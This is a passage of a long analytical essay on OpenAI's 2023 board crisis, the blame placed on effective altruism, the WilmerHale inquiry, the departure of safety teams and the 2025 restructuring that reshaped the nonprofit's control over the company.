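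Sutskever gave the best early evidence that worries about AI lay behind the dismissal. He told staff that it had been necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", and some took him to mean that Altman was moving too fast. The Information reported that employees had been arguing before the dismissal about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Eleven days before the dismissal, OpenAI had announced custom chatbots, a first step towards agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Platformer relayed a report that the chatbots' release had infuriated Sutskever.

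Altman was also trying to raise billions of dollars for a new company that would make AI chips. More chips could speed up AI development across the industry, so the directors of a charity meant to develop AI carefully had good reason to ask about the plan. It is unclear how much they knew about it.

Reuters reported that a research advance called Q* might have played a part in the dismissal. The system could reportedly do basic mathematics, which some observers took as a major step towards AGI. According to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), several other sources doubted both the importance of the advance and its connection to the dismissal. Nothing in the later testimony of Toner, McCauley or Sutskever has given the theory new support.

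The directors' statement was about candour, and Emmett Shear supported it on the night they appointed him. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, adding that their reasoning was "completely different". He said he had checked this before taking the job, and that he wouldn't have taken it unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models.

Shear is a fairly good witness. The directors had chosen him, so he had no obvious reason to protect Altman, and he shared some of the fears about AI that people were attributing to the board. But he had only just arrived, he knew only what the directors had told him, and he needed to reassure employees who were about to leave. If he did threaten to quit unless the directors gave him their full reasons, he can't have been sure he had heard everything.

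Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told employees on Saturday that the decision was not a response to anything in OpenAI's "safety or security/privacy practices", and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. His statement deserves less weight than Shear's because, by his own account, the executives were still trying to understand the directors' reasons.

The testimony from 2026 supports Shear's account. Toner described the problem as one of "honesty and candor", according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The complaints in the memo came from Sutskever and Murati. Neither belonged to the effective altruism movement, and both soon wanted Altman back.

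Shivon Zilis had no known tie to the movement either. Besides her complaint about ChatGPT, she testified that she had worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that Altman and Brockman had both invested in. Helion had no product yet, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field". She evidently didn't see these concerns as a reason to turn against Altman, because she sent him a friendly message after his dismissal and told him she had no idea what was going on.

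Murati testified that Altman kept telling people what they wanted to hear after he returned. Toner and McCauley had left the board by then, so they can't have been the source of that complaint.

### Honesty as a safety concern

Shear ruled out a *specific* disagreement on safety. A director could still have had no objection to any particular model but thought that she couldn't oversee dangerous ones under a chief executive she didn't believe. McCauley described something close to this at the trial, where, according to Local News Matters, she said there were growing doubts about whether the board was really supervising the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

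A simple calculation shows how beliefs about AI could have affected such a vote. Let *p* be the probability that the chief executive will hide something important, *D* the harm that a dismissal would prevent if he does, and *C* the cost of dismissing him. Dismissal makes sense when

*pD* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*D*.

If a director thinks the harm from Altman hiding something would be twice the harm from firing him, she needs to be more than 50 percent sure that he will hide something before she votes to fire him. If she thinks it would be twenty times as great, she needs to be only more than 5 percent sure. Two directors could therefore look at the same screenshots, agree on how dishonest Altman was and still vote differently, because one expected AI to become far more dangerous than the other did. Effective altruists who worry about AI tend to expect very great harm. Their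 ideas could have influenced two of the votes in this way even if the board had agreed about every release.

But *D* is only the harm that a dismissal would prevent, which might be very little if Altman took his staff to Microsoft, where no charity could overrule him. Suppose it were a tenth of the total harm. The director who had put the harm at twenty times the damage the dismissal would do would then have to put *D* at twice that damage, and she would need to be more than 50 percent sure again. Someone who fears powerful AI under Altman at OpenAI should also fear it under Altman at Microsoft. So a strong belief in the danger of AI was a reason to act on weaker evidence, but also a reason to think much harder about where Altman would go next.

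The directors didn't need effective altruism to reach their decision. A bank's directors might well dismiss a chief executive who kept hiding risks from them, and nobody would attribute that to a philosophy. D'Angelo and Sutskever, who did not belong to the movement, voted the same way as Toner and McCauley.

Toner and McCauley (2024) later connected the dismissal to safety themselves in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an article for The Economist. They wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They also repeated the charge that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", which OpenAI's new board denied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. They wrote the article six months after losing their seats and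 had good reason to present the dismissal as a matter of principle. Altman claims the same aim, having testified that he had not been trying to do anything "other than make safe AI and distribute it to humanity" (California Insider).

The dismissal was probably a safety decision in the limited sense that the directors thought they couldn't do their job, which included safety, with a chief executive they didn't trust. That is different from deciding to slow OpenAI down, which the directors had no plan to do if Shear was right that the board supported selling the models.

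### The theory of a coordinated plan

The best evidence for a plan is the directors' conversation with Anthropic about a merger. Toner was linked to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and through Karnofsky, her predecessor on the board and the husband of Daniela Amodei. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in October 2025, the lawyer asked him about these connections one at a time. Someone who already suspected a plot would find the sequence persuasive, because an effective altruist helped remove Altman and, by the end of the weekend, the board was discussing whether her predecessor's relatives should run OpenAI.

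After the transcript came out, Toner wrote, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," and disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that other directors had supported a merger (Marketing AI Institute).

Even if Toner had arranged the call, its timing suggests the board was improvising. The board spoke to Anthropic only after dismissing Altman, and the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. Anyone planning to hand OpenAI to Anthropic would surely have asked about those obstacles first. They would also have needed Sutskever's vote, and he was an unlikely ally. He hated the idea of a merger, had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, and testified that he had not spoken to her very often that year before they discussed Altman.

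Altman's side also saw the movement as a faction. According to press reports, OpenAI leaders told Sutskever shortly before the dismissal that they wanted effective altruists off the board, partly so that the press wouldn't portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". If this is true, Toner and McCauley had a reason to act quickly to keep their seats, even without instructions from anyone outside the board.

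Prominent effective altruists didn't act as if they had planned the dismissal. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to organisations linked to the movement, told Semafor during the crisis that he remained "confused". That is weak evidence, since he could have said the same if he had been involved. But he also said the crisis showed the "fragility" of relying on this kind of governance, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if he had helped plan the dismissal.

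### How the blame spread

The directors' vagueness helped this explanation spread. They had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, and two of them had an unusual affiliation, so reporters naturally looked there for the real reason. Gizmodo wrote that most of the directors had ties to effective altruism and called Sam Bankman-Fried the movement's most famous adherent. Bankman-Fried had run FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 after he defrauded its customers, and he had promised to give his fortune away. The headline of DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) shows the tone of some of the coverage.

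More careful writers also simplified the story. On 30 November, the Columbia Journalism Review described Toner as someone widely seen as a leading effective altruist, who wanted to go much more slowly than Altman. Her paper was about believable promises, but the Review described it as a study of the potential risks of AI research, which fitted the story better.

Investors had been relaxed about the nonprofit until it used its power. The week before the dismissal, Vinod Khosla told a conference that people got "hung up on structure" and asked who cared about it when the aim was to change the world. During the crisis he wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought the drama "came from trying to slow down AI" and would speed it up instead. He was probably right that it would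 weaken the people who wanted to go slower, but he assumed a motive that Shear had already denied.

On social media the favourite insult was "decel", short for decelerationist. It came from supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, who say that AI won't kill everyone and that people should build it faster. The label covered anyone who seemed to stand in the way, including people who wanted to pause AI research or test longer before a release, and directors who wanted their chief executive to be honest with them. By that weekend some users were attacking effective altruists, "decelerationists" and the "woke" as if they were one group. Grouping them this way made a confusing story easy to follow, by reducing it to a choice for or against progress.

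Some commentators rejected this account. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* objected to casting the people involved as doomers, accelerationists or altruists. It blamed weak governance, citing an inexperienced board that had not replaced three departed members and founders who had fallen out with one another. An opinion piece in Scientific American blamed "raw money power" for the collapse of the board. Both explain why the dismissal failed better than they explain why it happened. Effective altruist ideas could have influenced the vote even if money reversed it.

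Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. Toby Ord, another of the movement's founders, said the board formally had the power, but "a very large amount of power seems to reside with Altman personally", as well as with the employees and Microsoft (DailyAI). Online, some supporters of the movement called the affair a disaster and wanted Toner and McCauley to explain themselves or step down. Others answered that Sutskever had probably started it, and that the directors' duty was to the mission rather than to OpenAI's valuation.

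A few people compared the dismissal to FTX, as another case of effective altruists gaining control over billions of dollars and using it irresponsibly. The comparison is unfair on the central point, because Bankman-Fried stole from his customers, while Toner and McCauley used a legal power badly and had no financial stake in the outcome. Understandably, people who had spent a year apologising for FTX were unwilling to make that distinction.

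### What the movement lost

The effective altruism movement's clearest loss was two seats on OpenAI's board. But Toner and McCauley would have lost those seats even if nobody had heard of effective altruism, because they had tried to remove a chief executive and failed. The loss of the seats was therefore damage from the dismissal itself rather than from the backlash against the movement.

Tallinn noted that traders on a prediction market, where people bet on future events, expected the dismissal to turn out badly for AI risk. But their bets reflected what they thought during a chaotic week, and the market's website had received money from Bankman-Fried and other effective altruist donors, so its users may well have been close to the movement.

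The effective altruist label was already an embarrassment at OpenAI before Altman's dismissal, most likely because of FTX. Two months before the dismissal, OpenAI denied having effective altruists on its board. If its leaders wanted to remove them that autumn, that was also before any backlash over Altman. Platformer wrote during the crisis that the movement's reputation had "cratered" the year before.

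The collapse of FTX probably also made people blame effective altruism more for Altman's dismissal. Readers who knew the movement only through Bankman-Fried were ready to believe that its members had wrecked another company. This makes it hard to say how much each event damaged the movement's reputation. If, as an illustration, 60 percent of congressional offices would meet a group with effective altruist funding before FTX collapsed, 45 percent just before Altman's dismissal and 40 percent six months later, only 5 of the 20 points lost would have come after the dismissal. Some of those 5 might have been lost anyway if the earlier decline was still under way. Commentary about a ruined reputation usually compares the movement's standing before FTX collapsed with its standing after the dismissal.

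The episode may even have helped some of the movement's policy arguments. Semafor cited research from UCLA and Princeton finding that many of the AI safety community's recommendations amounted to letting companies regulate themselves. That position was harder to defend after the crisis. Lawfare wrote that the turmoil had highlighted the shortcomings of self-regulation, and Toner and McCauley used their experience to argue for laws. Tallinn similarly concluded that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". A legislator could accept these arguments and still think the directors had behaved foolishly.

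A past connection with effective altruism did not permanently keep people off OpenAI's board. Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined it in September 2026. But he was also a well-known safety researcher, so his appointment is weak evidence of how the company would treat someone whose main qualification was a career in effective altruist organisations.

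## The settlement, the inquiry and the new board

The directors had lost the staff's support by Tuesday, 21 November 2023, but under OpenAI's bylaws only the directors could elect their successors, so Altman could not lawfully get a new board without their votes. He wanted everyone who had supported his dismissal to resign. The directors wanted to keep one of their own on the board, keep Altman off it, and have outsiders investigate what had happened.

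### What each side gained

| Term of the settlement | Who gained |
|---|---|
| Altman returns as chief executive, and Brockman returns too | Altman, the staff and Microsoft |
| Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board | Altman |
| D'Angelo stays on the board | The departing directors |
| Altman and Brockman get no board seats at first | The departing directors |
| Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers join the board | Both sides, with reservations |
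| A law firm investigates the dismissal | The departing directors |

Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, was reportedly on the investors' list of replacements. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was harder to agree on. When Altman proposed the three-man board to Microsoft's leaders, the company's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Altman replied that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company. Summers therefore looks more like a concession by Altman than an ally of his, though Altman consented to both him and Taylor.

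Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, OpenAI announced a week later. It gave up the position in July 2024.

The departing directors' leverage was their board seats, and once they resigned, they had no way to enforce the terms of the settlement. OpenAI did not announce a minimum time that Altman would stay off the board or promise to publish the results of the inquiry. It left both decisions to Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

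### What the lawyers found

According to Ronan Farrow, who investigated the crisis for the New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, the old directors had demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving (The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*). Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and on 8 December they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives.

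OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024:

- A breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal. Concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors, customers or business partners did not.
- The directors' statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
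- They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.
- They had broad discretion to dismiss him and acted within it, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding does little to clear Altman, because the directors could dismiss a chief executive without cause and never had to show that his conduct left them no choice. The important question was whether he had misled them. The summary confirms that the directors believed he had not been candid, but it leaves out whether they were right and what had caused the loss of trust. It also rules out concerns about what he told investors, customers and business partners, but the directors' complaint was about what he had told the board.

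The summary reflects better on the old directors than its headline finding suggests. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The criticism that they acted too hastily was fair, and Sutskever later made it himself.

### How much the inquiry proves

WilmerHale reported to two men who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. If they had found against him, they would have had to consider dismissing him again, with the staff presumably just as ready to leave. An endorsement from a committee under that pressure is weak evidence that he was honest, even if the lawyers did their work well. To use invented figures, if such a committee would endorse an honest chief executive 95 percent of the time and a dishonest one 80 percent of the time, someone who had thought the two equally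 likely should raise the probability that he was honest from 50 percent to only about 54 percent, which is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80).

D'Angelo's support is more informative, because he had read Sutskever's memo and voted to dismiss Altman. Taylor said the board, which until that day's election consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty or decided that OpenAI couldn't do without him.

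Accounts also differ on the scope of the lawyers' inquiry. The blogger thezvi, summarising the New Yorker's 2026 investigation, wrote that it concentrated on possible crimes and on finding a way to clear Altman. OpenAI's summary describes a broader inquiry, covering the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others that the lawyers found. A full report would show which description is more accurate.

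The New Yorker found that WilmerHale had produced no written report and had given its findings only in oral briefings. This surprised many employees. Farrow told The Verge that the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom had led to published reports of hundreds of pages, whereas OpenAI issued a press release of about 800 words. OODAloop had written in March 2024 that the lawyers "submitted their report", which most readers would have taken to mean a document.

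There were legitimate reasons not to write a report. Witnesses might have spoken more freely without one, and a document could leak or end up in court. Musk had sued OpenAI about a week before the summary came out. But directors who joined later couldn't read the findings, so they depended on someone to brief them.

Altman told the New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow also thought the claim was untrue, though he allowed that someone might have misinformed Altman. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the inquiry might make another one necessary. This gives the accusation some support, because directors who had heard the full findings would have had less reason to say so. If the source is right, some directors were supervising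 Altman while knowing little more than the press had reported about why their predecessors dismissed him.

Toner and McCauley didn't contest the outcome in March. They wished the new board well and said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). When Toner and McCauley criticised Altman more openly that May, Taylor and Summers replied that they had found him "highly forthcoming". But the dispute was about how he had treated the old board, and a commenter on *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that he would of course seem forthcoming to a new one at first.

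### The new directors

Altman rejoined the board the day the summary came out, less than four months after agreeing to stay off it, but Brockman did not get his seat back. Altman apologised for his dispute with a former director, which he said he should have handled "with more grace and care".

Taylor had promised a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". These are the people who joined after the crisis, up to the end of 2024:

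| Director | Joined | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Software executive |
| Lawrence Summers | November 2023 | Economist and former Treasury secretary |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | Chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart |
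| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired general who had led the National Security Agency |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety of AI systems |

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones (Piedmont Exedra). She was right in March 2024, when the directors OpenAI had added knew how to run large organisations but none was known for work on AI risk. Kolter's election five months later partly met her objection, and he knew more about the technical side of AI safety than Toner or McCauley did.

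Satya Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann for the board and objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. None of Microsoft's candidates had a safety background either. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That was a sensible response to the chaos he had just seen, but he was treating the dismissal as the main danger.

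The board also made some changes that the old directors might have welcomed. It strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, which was relevant to complaints like the one about the OpenAI Startup Fund, and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Toner had said that staff were afraid to speak up about Altman, but a hotline helps with that only if the directors who read the complaints are willing to act on them.

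### The end of two safety teams

OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over four years. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, a fivefold increase in the company's total computing power would have reduced the team's share to 4 percent.

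Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The report relied on unnamed sources, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had come to "take a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and he soon joined Anthropic. Like Campbell, he had sided with Altman's supporters and then left over safety. He had called for the old board to resign during the crisis, so his criticism is hard to attribute to loyalty to it.

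Other researchers left around the same time, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That August, he estimated that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety there and about 16 remained. His count depends on whom he included, and he was a critic of OpenAI by then, but he had worked with many of the people he counted.

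The AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked, studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Campbell could have looked for another job at OpenAI but saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. She testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that work.

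OpenAI kept working on safety after it dissolved these teams. It moved some people into other research groups, and a separate team still tested models for dangerous capabilities. A safety researcher inside a product group may have more influence on a release than one in a separate team. But she answers to a manager with a product to finish, and nobody can easily check how much computing power her work receives.

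### The price of speaking after leaving

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were not allowed to mention the agreement. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such a provision and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the episode resembled what the old board had complained about, because he again denied knowing something he had been in a good position to know.

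OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them within days of the first report. The terms predated the crisis, so Altman's return didn't cause them. But they would have made it harder for the old directors to learn from former employees, who otherwise had less to fear from Altman than current staff did.

### A committee with Altman on it

On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the board. Directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, and the other five members were OpenAI employees. Altman, as chief executive, was therefore helping to review safety decisions for which he was responsible.

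In September, OpenAI made the committee an independent body chaired by Kolter, with the power to delay a release, and Altman left it. It was the part of the new structure closest to what Toner and McCauley had wanted, a few directors with a right to safety information before a launch.

### Crisis or commercial growth?

Some of this would probably have happened without the crisis. Campbell testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products during her years there, and Anthropic's founders had left long before the dismissal. ChatGPT's success also meant that serving millions of customers required the same chips the Superalignment team needed, which would tempt a company to put long-term research last under any board.

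If the crisis were the main cause, safety should have become less of a priority at OpenAI but not at its competitors. Farrow describes a decline across the industry. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, he said that safety had fallen out of favour in Silicon Valley and Washington, and that AI companies were in "something of a race to the bottom". This suggests competition was the more important cause. But Farrow also thinks Altman's campaign to return helped spread the idea that caution had no place in such a race. If he is right, the crisis affected the competitors too, and comparing them with OpenAI understates its effect.

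The evidence that the crisis affected OpenAI's safety work is strongest for the Superalignment team. Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's joint leader, lost his board seat after November and largely withdrew from the company. The team therefore lost its most powerful advocate as computing power was becoming scarcer. The crisis probably hastened the team's end, perhaps by a year or more. The link to the AGI Readiness team is much weaker, since OpenAI kept that team for almost a year after Altman returned. The resignations and bad press of May 2024 did more than the dismissal to bring about the Safety and Security Committee.

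The crisis directly caused the change of directors, though Altman had already been trying to remove Toner and might have succeeded without it. If nobody had tried to dismiss Altman, Leike's team would probably still have been short of chips in early 2024, but it could have taken its complaint to a chief scientist with a vote on the board.

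## The 2025 restructuring and who can overrule OpenAI's management now

After Altman's return, the nonprofit board still had the legal power to dismiss him. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and give money to health care, education and science. OpenAI dropped this plan in May 2025, and the nonprofit kept part of its control in the restructuring that October.

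### How the plan to end nonprofit control failed

Two state attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the plan: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds charitable assets. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal.

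A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations opposed to the plan petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. That month a coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and campaigners published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which argued that building AGI is only one way to pursue OpenAI's mission, and that directors who gave up control over how the company develops AGI would breach their legal duty to the public. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

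On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She has an interest in taking the credit, but the claim is believable, because a lawsuit from either of them could have held up the deal for years. The former employees had no such power, but they gave the attorneys general arguments they could use and made it harder for them to approve the plan quietly.

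Musk probably contributed less. He had asked for a court order to block the plan, but in February 2025 the judge called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch, and California declined to join his case. He may have helped unintentionally, since the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by him. Such rights protect both the mission and the managers from investors.

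Not For Private Gain pointed out in a follow-up letter that under the May plan, the new company's directors would still have no primary duty to the mission. OpenAI did not change its position publicly, and in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) its lawyers accused the April petitioners of "serious misconceptions". But the talks continued until October, when OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions and the attorneys general agreed not to object.

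### What the Foundation kept

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares with the right to vote for directors.

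The Foundation's board may give up these shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a material cut in the shares' rights. This gives the attorney general time to sue but no veto.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and with the December 2024 plan:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
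|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and can veto safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
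| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | No | No |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan and a significant downgrade from the old structure, and both judgments are fair. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could have overruled any decision the business made. Today they can do so directly only on safety or security matters, and OpenAI hasn't published its definitions of those terms. On other matters, such as lobbying or prices, the company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns.

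### Shares, votes and the end of the caps

Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company, which left about 47 percent for employees and other investors. Unlike the limited partners of 2023, these shareholders can vote to remove members of the company's board. A two-thirds majority can remove directors, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

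If every share has one vote, the Foundation's opponents would need 66.7 percent of all votes to remove a director. The Foundation holds 26 percent, so they would need nine in ten of the remaining votes, which they couldn't get without Microsoft. The Foundation could also choose the replacements, so shareholders can remove individual directors but can't install their own. Issuing new shares would shrink the Foundation's percentage and make removal easier.

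Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, according to Fortune (2025), although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI exists, whichever comes first.

Whether the charity gained from the end of the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to keep it simple, that all investors and employees would have reached their caps when the company had produced a total value of *K*. Under the old terms the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of *K* and everything above it. Now it receives 26 percent of the total, *X*. The old terms would have been better for the nonprofit when

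0.02*K* + (*X* − *K*) > 0.26*X*, which is the same as *X* > 1.32*K*.

If *K* were $1 trillion and OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $260 billion under the new terms instead of $20 billion under the old ones. If OpenAI were worth $3 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $780 billion instead of just over $2 trillion. The nonprofit therefore does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes an enormous business, but worse if AGI makes it richer than any company in history, which is the outcome the caps were meant for.

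This calculation leaves out the warrant, which gives the Foundation more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get. It also hasn't published all the caps, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

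The stake turned a nearly dormant charity into a rich one. The nonprofit's expenses had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026, the nonprofit promised at least $1 billion in grants over the following year.

### Nine people on both boards

The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. The settlement gave the Foundation a year to add a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

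Paul Christiano took that seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Axios reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him as a director of the nonprofit and only a non-voting observer at the company. The Foundation now has 11 directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the settlement. Nine of them also sit on the company's board.

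A Foundation director who thinks the company's board has failed would therefore have to persuade a majority made up mostly of the people she is criticising. The attorneys general saw the problem and required annual training to remind directors on both boards that their duties are to the mission. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It may help an honest director who has lost track of which board she is acting for, but a director who sits on both boards would still be overseeing herself.

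Outside business ties add to the difficulty. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The board's chairman, Bret Taylor, runs a software company that partners with OpenAI. Under the settlement, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. These ties do not prove that anyone voted for his own benefit.

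In July 2026 two bankers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their arrival with a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* said Vince would chair the audit committee and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the listing could come as early as late 2026. A company about to sell shares to the public needs directors who understand finance. Both banks are also OpenAI customers, and OpenAI features them on its website.

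### What the safety committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its members may consider only the mission in their decisions. It can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own tests. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

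Toner and McCauley had no comparable power. In 2023, a director who suspected that a model had not gone through its safety review could ask questions, try to win over a majority of the board, or try to remove the chief executive. The committee can hold back the model without removing the chief executive, which gives the staff much less reason to revolt.

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held up a model "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee has real authority, and Not For Private Gain (2026) gave OpenAI credit for it. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because a few days mattered little to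 them. It would be a harder test of the committee's authority if it refused to let OpenAI release a finished flagship model while a competitor was launching its own.

The committee also gets most of its information from the company. Kolter may attend all of the company's board meetings and must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety. If managers leave something out of the directors' papers, as Altman allegedly did in 2023, Kolter won't see it. He could ask for it, since the company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. But *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that anyone works full time on overseeing the company for the Foundation. By September 2026, the Foundation also had no chief executive.

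Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see this as a gap. He testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", while the company does the research and "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. Still, the description is odd because the charity's main remaining power over the business concerns safety.

Christiano brings the committee more expertise. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and has advised the US government on AI safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years,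 and called the numbers subjective. He also wrote that his joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify.

### What Musk's lawsuit decided

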